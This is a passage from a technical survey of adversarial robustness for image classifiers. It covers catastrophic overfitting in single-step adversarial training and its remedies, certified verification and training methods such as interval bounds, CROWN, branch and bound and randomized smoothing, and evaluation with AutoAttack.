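Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The average cosine between the two, which they call gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the collapse occurred. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies faint noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure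 to particular filters.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found the same bend by varying the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. The network had trained at 8/255 and resisted steps of 6/255 well, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255, a smaller step in the same direction.

The network does not recover because the training loss barely differs between robust and collapsed weights. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average of past weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy against ten-step PGD lost between 69% and 77% of its value. Also, once FGSM perturbations have become harmless, the network is in effect training on clean images.

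Other accounts describe the same collapse at a different level. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network loses almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to react to a planted trigger. Neither conflicts with the explanation based on lost local linearity, which remains the most useful because researchers can use it to decide what to measure and penalise.

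### Remedies and their limits

The random start only raises the radius at which the collapse occurs. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255 and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy fell to zero even with the random start. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger radii.

They also disputed the reason the random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it shows the network more varied perturbations, including ones inside the ball instead of only at its corners. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD training to use corners only, robust accuracy stayed at about 50.6%. Their explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is better over short distances. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square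 change per pixel value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

At ε = 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives an average perturbation of about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached almost the same robust accuracy, 45.4% compared with 45.6%, when training was stopped before any collapse. With a random start, a step of 16/255 gives the full 8/255, which is consistent with the second zero in the table.

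But length cannot be the whole story. In N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, the random noise typically reaches up to 2ε and the perturbation is left unclipped. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the result is about 1.5 times as long as a plain FGSM perturbation. Yet N-FGSM resists the collapse better than the random start, at no extra cost. De Palma and colleagues say that it is sufficient for smaller perturbations, and that larger radii need an explicit penalty on non-linearity. (They also show that losses from certified training can prevent the collapse.)

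Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign is such a penalty. It adds one minus the gradient alignment to the loss, so training keeps the gradients in the ball pointing the same way. It prevented the collapse at every CIFAR-10 radius they tried, up to 32/255. Training took three times as long as with FGSM, because the penalty contains a gradient that training has to differentiate through. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that aligning the network's output scores instead of its gradients halves the training time, and that adding noise to the images can replace the alignment.

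Results on ImageNet differ from those on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

Later methods try to detect the bend in the loss surface as it forms. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, compares the image gradient before the FGSM step with the one after it. The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights also produces it. If the two gradients differ too much, SORA shortens the attack step for the next batch. In their FGSM run, a similar measure of gradient agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

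Teymourian and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from PathMNIST, a set of small medical images outside the usual datasets. Against AutoAttack at radius 8/255, N-FGSM scored 1.9% and SORA scored 35.5%. The researchers searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. A remedy tuned on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on a developer's own data, and searching for new settings uses up some of the time that the single-step attack saved.

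During training, Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves. After each epoch, the program runs ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If robust accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed this reset by an epoch and cut the final robust accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. The method also needs extra loss terms that keep the scores for clean and attacked images close together, because with plain FGSM training the average drifts too.

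### How much of the gap remains

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods, using the same small networks, 100 epochs and no extra data for each. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack at radius 8/255, averaged over three runs, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
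| FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 1,902 |
| Free | 44.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 2,605 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 7,027 |

(CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training.)

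Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row, which also uses them. LIET still comes within half a point of that row on all three datasets, in about 40% of the time or less. On CIFAR-10, it closes about 96% of the gap between plain FGSM and PGD. Pan's later method reaches 50.45%, 27.15% and 20.47% on the three datasets, in roughly half the time of PGD training. GradAlign saves little time, and on Tiny ImageNet it took longer than PGD.

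So for small networks at radius 8/255, the gap is nearly closed. There is less evidence for larger networks or radii. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% for the random start, even with training stopped at the best moment, and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. The benchmark has no results at that radius. Pan co-authored the benchmark, LIET and the newest method, so tests by other groups would help.

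These methods can also be unreliable. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but fails on the two harder datasets. Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the resets and in none of four with them, but Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

### Failures that only a stronger attack reveals

Developers could not have discovered catastrophic overfitting by testing with FGSM, the attack used in training, because accuracy against it roughly doubles during the collapse. Testing with PGD revealed the problem, but a few steps of PGD may not be enough. As one of Pan's networks collapsed, its accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke it.

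Ten-step PGD can also miss a failure. ELLE, another method that penalises non-linearity, averaged 50.7% against ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, 47.2% against fifty steps and 32.5% against AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores varied so widely between the three runs that at least one network must have been close to defenceless. One of Pan's own unprotected runs kept a high score against ten-step PGD on the held-out images after it lost its robustness on the test images. Pan knows of no measurement on the held-out images that would have detected this failure.

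## How certified methods produce a guarantee

Certified methods bound how much any allowed perturbation can change a model's output, rather than searching for a harmful perturbation. Deterministic methods compute bounds on the network's scores over the whole perturbation ball. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, and a small change to the input can shift that vote only by a limited amount.

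The earlier toy network computes |x| as a + b, where a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x) and x is between −1 and 1. If its margin is 1.5 − a − b, the network is safe because the margin never drops below 0.5. A good attack returns 0.5 and one that gets stuck at x = 0 returns 1.5, but neither result rules out a lower margin elsewhere.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small digit classifier with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, at radius 0.1. The network still classified the worst image they found as an "eight". An exhaustive search then found a version of the same digit within that radius that the network classified as a "two".

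### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps two numbers for every neuron: a lower and an upper limit on the values it can take over all allowed inputs. It starts with the pixels, each of which lies within ε of its original value, and works forward through the layers. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b from the previous layer's values z. If μ holds the midpoints of the intervals for z, and r their half-widths, the new intervals have

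μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are there because each input may sit at whichever end of its interval pushes the result furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u) when its input lies between l and u.

In the |x| network, the input to each ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, and the output from 0 to 1. Each output therefore has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5. The margin has midpoint 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so IBP places it between −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower bound is negative, IBP can't certify the network. The bound is loose because IBP bounds a and b separately, although both depend on the same x.

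Gowal and colleagues reduce this error at the last layer by bounding the margin directly instead of bounding each score separately. Suppose a neuron h lies between 0 and 1, the correct label scores 2h + 0.5 and a wrong label scores 2h. The margin is always 0.5. But if we bound the scores separately, the lowest score for the correct label is 0.5 and the highest for the wrong label is 2, which gives a worst-case margin of −1.5. Subtracting the two formulas first cancels h and gives the exact margin of 0.5.

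No similar method reduces the error in the earlier layers, where it usually grows with depth. IBP's attraction is its speed, since bounding a network takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

### Linear bounds and unstable neurons

A tighter method bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants, so that the bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on the input. Only the ReLUs need approximating, since everything else in the network is already linear. Many ReLUs don't need it either. If the input t to a ReLU has a lower limit l of at least 0, the ReLU is always on and simply passes t along. If the upper limit u is at most 0, it is always off. A ReLU is unstable if l is negative and u is positive, because some allowed inputs switch it on and others switch it off. For an unstable ReLU,

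αt ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

In the |x| network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these, x cancels and a + b ≤ 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is exact and proves the network safe.

In a deep network, the program starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the pixels remain. The result is a linear function w·x + c that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball around x₀ is w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₁, the same formula that gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier.

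In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) made bounds of this kind fast enough to use in training. Replacing ReLUs with lines turns verification into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving one for every image and every wrong label would take too long, but they showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound on the solution. Their lower line is parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It lets the two slopes differ and chooses the lower one separately for each neuron. CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than an earlier method with parallel lines, and bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about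 a minute on one processor core.

Sometimes even the best lines are not enough. Let the margin be

0.6 − max(0, x + 0.5) + 2 · max(0, x),

with x again between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. The upper line for the first ReLU is 0.75(x + 1), so the margin is at least −0.15 + (2α − 0.75)x. A slope of α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.9, and a slope of 1 gives −1.4. The best slope, 0.375, gives −0.15, which is much closer but still can't certify a safe network. (Later versions of CROWN search for good slopes by gradient ascent. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, the search can stop at any time.)

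### Branch and bound

Methods that may fail to certify a safe network are called incomplete. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time, and most of the current ones use branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one in which it is on and one in which it is off.
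3. Bound the margin in each case. A case with a positive bound needs no more work.
4. Split every remaining case on another unstable ReLU, and continue until none is left or an actual adversarial example turns up.

Splitting at x = 0 is enough to certify the last example. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs are on and the margin is 0.1 + x, which is at least 0.1. If x is negative, the second ReLU is off and the first has an input between −0.5 and 0.5. Its upper line is then 0.5(x + 1), which never exceeds 0.5, so the margin is again at least 0.1. With the same split, even IBP finds the correct minimum of 0.5 on both sides in the |x| network, because one of the network's two ReLUs is off on each side.

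Once a case has no unstable ReLUs left, the verifier can solve it exactly, but 30 unstable ReLUs can produce about a billion cases. Practical verifiers therefore depend on bounds tight enough to settle most cases early, and on good heuristics for choosing which ReLU to split.

A split also adds information that plain linear bounds can't use. Suppose two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a split has added the condition x − y ≥ 0. Bound propagation still uses only the two ranges. Earlier verifiers passed such conditions to a linear-programming solver, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead subtracts β(x − y) from the margin, where β ≥ 0. This never raises the margin where the condition holds, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin there. The program then adjusts β by gradient ascent to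 make the bound as high as possible. On a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, this was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver.

The verifier built on this work, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code at their direction. The competition still includes the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. Proofs that originally took between seconds and days now have a limit of 116 seconds.

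Larger networks remain slow to verify. One of the competition's organisers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained specifically for verification, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and these alone took nearly 35 days of computing. Timeouts can distort comparisons between networks. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks tested at radius 2/255, the wider one had lower certified accuracy (60.3% compared with 66.0%), but the verifier left more of its images undecided (14.3% compared with 6.6%). The wider network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, so it may well be the more robust of the two.

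Branch and bound hardly works for networks trained only against PGD. Melis and colleagues tried to verify the first ten test images on each of five such networks, again with 1,000 seconds per image, and could not verify any of the images. One of the five was an MNIST network that AutoAttack failed to fool on 99.0% of test digits, so it may be very robust, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

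### What a deterministic proof covers

Each proof applies to one image, one network and one perturbation radius, so a new image needs a new proof. A certified accuracy of 66% is a statistic about test images and gives no guarantee for the next photograph a user submits.

The user could run the verifier on that photograph too. Its correct label is unknown, but the verifier can still try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of it. As Wong and Kolter point out, this check catches every adversarial example within the threat model. If an attacker has changed the network's answer by altering an image by at most ε, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different answer, so the proof must fail. The check will also flag some harmless images, and every prediction now takes as much computation as a proof.

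The proof also depends on the verifier's arithmetic and software being correct. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the decision boundary may be classified differently depending on how the network is run. Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems, and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

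### Training with the bound

Ordinary and PGD-trained networks are hard to verify, so developers put the bound into the training loss. IBP training computes the cross-entropy loss from worst-case scores, using the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label. These bounds come from matrix multiplications and ReLUs, so training software can differentiate them with respect to the weights.

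Gowal and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and this worst-case loss. They start training with the ordinary loss alone and a radius of zero, then slowly raise the radius to its target while raising the weight on the worst-case loss to one half. They found that training was stable only when the radius increased gradually.

Such loose bounds are still useful because training changes the network until they become tight. Suppose the margin in the |x| network is 1.5 − v(a + b), where v is a weight that training can adjust. The true minimum is 1.5 − v, and the IBP bound is 1.5 − 2v. At v = 1, the IBP bound is −0.5, so IBP can't certify the network. If training lowers v to 0.7, the bound rises to 0.1 and IBP can certify it. The network then responds less to its input than it safely could, which in a real classifier lowers clean accuracy.

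With this method, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy of a single network on MNIST from 80.7% to 92.0% at radius 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 from 21.8% to 32.0% at radius 8/255. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.1% at radius 1/255, which is low but far above the 0.1% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

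IBP training takes little compute because it needs no attack, and the bounds add about two forward passes to each step. The finished model is an ordinary network that makes a prediction in one pass. The main drawbacks are lower accuracy and the compute needed for proofs if developers want to certify images for which the IBP bound is too loose.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Bounds that certify more images on a given network are usually worse to train with, contrary to what one would expect. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five different bounds. They measured each bound's tightness by how many digits it could certify, across a range of radii, on a separate, normally trained network. The last column gives certified accuracy at radius 0.3, using the same bound for training and for the proof.

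| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Parallel lines (Wong and Kolter) | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

(hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP uses CROWN for the final scores and IBP for everything before them.)

Jovanović and colleagues proved that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse than a looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP and still does worse, so gradient descent must be failing to find the good weights. They attribute this failure to two properties of the tighter bounds.

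Some certified bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single neuron whose output is max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the weight being trained. CROWN bounds the max term from below with a line whose slope is 0 when w is zero or negative and 1 when w is positive. Its lower bound on the output is therefore 1 at w = 0, but drops to almost 0 as soon as w becomes positive, and then rises in step with w. The gradient at w = 0.5 does not show that the bound is much better when w is zero or slightly negative.

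Jovanović and colleagues call the other property sensitivity. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change in straight segments. The upper line for an unstable ReLU contains the ratio u/(u − l), and when such ratios pass through several layers, the bounds can become extremely complicated functions of the weights, with many poor solutions where training can get stuck. IBP avoids both jumps and high sensitivity, parallel lines avoid only the jumps, and CROWN avoids neither.

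This explanation fits the results, but it was tested on only five bounds. Attempts to repair one property usually damaged another, and no repaired bound beat IBP. Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They kept the bounds unchanged and averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens the poor solutions. In one comparison, this raised the certified accuracy of training with CROWN's bounds from 90.0% to 91.9%, ahead of the 91.2% that IBP reached with ordinary gradients. The tight bounds were evidently good enough once gradient descent could optimise them effectively. However, the gain over IBP was small, and most recent methods improve on IBP in another way.

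### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

Hybrid methods train on something between an attack's loss and the IBP loss.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball. It first runs an attack, then places a box of radius λε around the point the attack finds, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball. In the |x| network with λ = 0.1, an attack that ends at x = 1 gives a box from 0.8 to 1. The second ReLU is off throughout this box, so IBP finds the exact minimum margin of 0.5. Fewer neurons are unstable over a small box, and training no longer has to guard against combinations that can't occur. But SABR ignores everything outside the box, so if the attack is poor, training can miss worse points elsewhere in the ball.

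MTL-IBP, which De Palma proposed with other colleagues, mixes the two losses directly:

L = (1 − α) L_PGD + α L_IBP.

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slope in CROWN. The loss gives PGD training at α = 0 and pure IBP training at α = 1. De Palma and colleagues call losses that can move smoothly between the two "expressive", and credit them with the best certified results. Melis and colleagues replace the PGD term with one that penalises differences between the network's outputs on attacked images and the outputs of a PGD-trained teacher network on clean ones.

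None of these losses is a guarantee. Suppose the margin in the |x| network is 0.8 − |x|, so the network misclassifies x = 1. An attack stuck at x = 0 returns a loss of 0.37, IBP gives 1.46, and mixing the two with α = 0.1 gives 0.48. The mixture does not prove the network safe, as a true worst-case loss that low would, so the proof still has to come from branch and bound.

Hybrid training therefore loses less accuracy than pure IBP training, but proving robustness takes more computation. In the CIFAR-10 results collected by Melis and colleagues, pure IBP training reached 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, while MTL-IBP reached 78.8% and 64.4%. At radius 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.3%, but certified accuracy rose only from 35.3% to 35.4%. The six networks that produced 35 days of timeouts were all trained with MTL-IBP. Each training step also has to compute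 both the attack and the bounds.

Choosing α takes some care. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the IBP term of their method from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy against AutoAttack kept rising. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed because the verifier could no longer prove much about the networks.

Some researchers build the bound into the architecture instead. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz for the ℓ∞ norm, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An attacker can lower the correct label's score by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so any image with a margin above 2ε is safe. Checking this takes one forward pass. SortNet, a network of this type, has the highest certified accuracy in the same collection at radius 8/255 (40.4%), but it does much worse than the hybrids at 2/255.

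### Randomized smoothing

Unlike all the methods so far, which rely on the network's internals, randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when random noise is added to every pixel value. The noise is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Lécuyer and colleagues with popularising the idea, in a 2019 paper whose guarantee was looser than it had to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. Suppose f returns label A on a fraction p_A of noisy copies of x, and returns every other label on at most a fraction p_B. Then g returns A for every image within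 an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see where this comes from, imagine an attacker who moves x by a distance d. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d without changing its shape. The attacker does best if the region where f returns A ends in a flat boundary at right angles to the move, because then the cloud loses label A as fast as possible. A fraction p_A of the cloud was on the A side, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre. After the move, the fraction still on that side is

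Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

By the same reasoning, the strongest rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Label A keeps winning as long as its minimum share exceeds the rival's maximum, which is true when d is less than R. A classifier with exactly such flat boundaries would change its answer at R, so no larger radius can follow from p_A and p_B alone.

For example, suppose σ is 0.25, 90% of noisy copies receive label A, and the other 10% all receive one other label. Then R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

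### Sampling the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues is:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as A.
2. Classify a large new sample, such as 100,000 copies, and count how many receive label A.
3. Compute from this count a lower confidence limit for p_A, chosen so that it exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 0.001.
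4. If the limit is above one half, return A with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The formula in the last step assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival. The second sample has to be new because A won the first one, where its share may have been high by luck.

The sample size limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive label A, p_A might be slightly below 1. A value of 0.99993 would still produce a unanimous sample with probability 0.001, so 0.99993 is the highest lower bound on p_A that the procedure can give. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95. Using ten times as many copies raises this only to about 1.09.

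A larger σ raises the ceiling on the certified radius in proportion, but it also hides more of the image. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on very noisy images, so developers usually train f on noisy images, which takes little more computation than ordinary training. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook* also reports that combining the noise with adversarial training, which carries no guarantee by itself, gave some of the largest certified radii of its time.

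Most of the computation for smoothing happens after training. Each certificate takes about 100,000 passes through the network. A prediction without a certificate takes fewer, perhaps hundreds or thousands, while an ordinary network needs only one. The method works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and in 2019 no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-sized ImageNet.

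The guarantee applies only to g, and f remains as easy to fool as before. The guarantee is also probabilistic, so at a failure probability of 0.001, a test on 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average. Since a user can only estimate g's answer by voting, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius may still cause the procedure to abstain, because the vote can be almost tied near the edge of that radius. The procedure will rarely return a wrong label in such cases.

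An attacker can also use the sampling procedure. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses it to certify that g gives the same wrong label to every image within some distance of an adversarial example.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The certified region is an ℓ2 ball, whereas most of the research on adversarial training uses ℓ∞ balls. An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ ball only if it reaches the corners, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the corners of a ball of radius 8/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of

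(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

This distance is far above the ceiling of 0.95. At σ = 0.25, certifying a single image at this distance would take about four trillion unanimous votes. If σ were raised to 0.46, 100,000 votes could certify it, but the typical noise on each pixel value would then be almost half the full brightness range. At 2/255 the corners are 0.43 away, and about 96% of the vote is enough at σ = 0.25.

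The problem grows with the size of the image. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of only a third of one brightness step. The same certificate covers changes that an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 leaves out, such as moving a single pixel value by 127 steps. Neither threat model contains the other, and a developer who needs ℓ∞ guarantees at the usual radii will do better with IBP-based training. Researchers have tried other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook* lists several negative results on the limits of smoothing.

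### Removing the noise first

If noise limits f, one remedy is to remove the noise before classifying the image. The proof places no conditions on f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, and the certificate then covers the two together.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are very good denoisers. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined one with an existing image classifier without retraining either. For each vote, their method adds Gaussian noise to the image, finds the stage of the diffusion process at which images contain that much noise, and rescales the noisy image to match. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and the classifier labels the result. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The 2022 classifier was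 also much stronger, so the denoiser does not account for the whole gain.

This removes almost all of the training for a developer who can download both models. Proving and predicting take more computation, because each of the 100,000 votes behind a certificate now requires running a large diffusion model as well as the classifier.

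## Measuring robustness with a standard set of attacks

Adversarial training produces no certificate, so developers judge the trained network by attacking it and counting the test images it still classifies correctly. The result depends on the attack as well as the network, as the gap between FGSM and PGD scores showed. If developers each choose their own attack, a defence can look better than its rivals simply because its developers used a weaker attack.

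*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and needs no tuning. It has become the standard measure of empirical robust accuracy.

### Counting the worst result for each image

Suppose a network classifies ten clean images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B fools it on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack fails on seven images, so a paper that used only one of them would report 70% robust accuracy. Together, the attacks show that five of the ten images have an adversarial example within the allowed radius, so true robust accuracy is at most 50%.

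AutoAttack therefore counts an image as an error if any of its attacks succeeds. This can't underestimate a network's robustness, because each of these images has an altered version that the network gets wrong. Adding an attack either leaves the score unchanged or brings it closer to true robust accuracy. The gain is largest when the attacks succeed on different images. If B had succeeded on the same three images as A, the combined score would still be 70%.

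### A version of PGD that sets its own step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD). Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and the best choice varies from model to model. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these is true:

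- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the last check left the step size alone, and the attack has found no higher loss since.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point it has found. Each move also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the long early steps from changing direction too abruptly. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps.

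Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. But the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the best single version of PGD. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with a new one lowered the average to 48.5%.

### Two losses

The cross-entropy loss can leave an attack with no direction to follow. Its gradient with respect to the image is

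(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct label, z_y is that label's score, and the sum runs over the wrong labels i. When the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. APGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would do no harm if computers did not round.

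If a network has two labels and the correct one's score leads by 1, the factor 1 − p_y is 0.27. Multiplying both scores by 200 changes none of the network's answers, but it shrinks the factor to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had this problem. Its accuracy was 79.7% against APGD with the cross-entropy loss, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%, but only 41.2% against APGD with the new loss.

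The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), logits being another name for the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the top three scores are 5, 4 and 1, and the correct label has the 5, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 200 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when the model's prediction is wrong.

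The DLR attack in AutoAttack is also targeted. An untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong label currently scores highest, and may fail even when another label would have worked. The targeted version, which uses a slightly different denominator, makes a separate run for each of the nine wrong labels that score highest on the clean image, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network, this lowered accuracy under attack from 48.4% to 35.9%, even though the untargeted attack had five random starts. Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted. It worked best against randomised networks, where an image that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next run, so the attack has to greatly reduce confidence in the correct label.

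### Two attacks of a different kind

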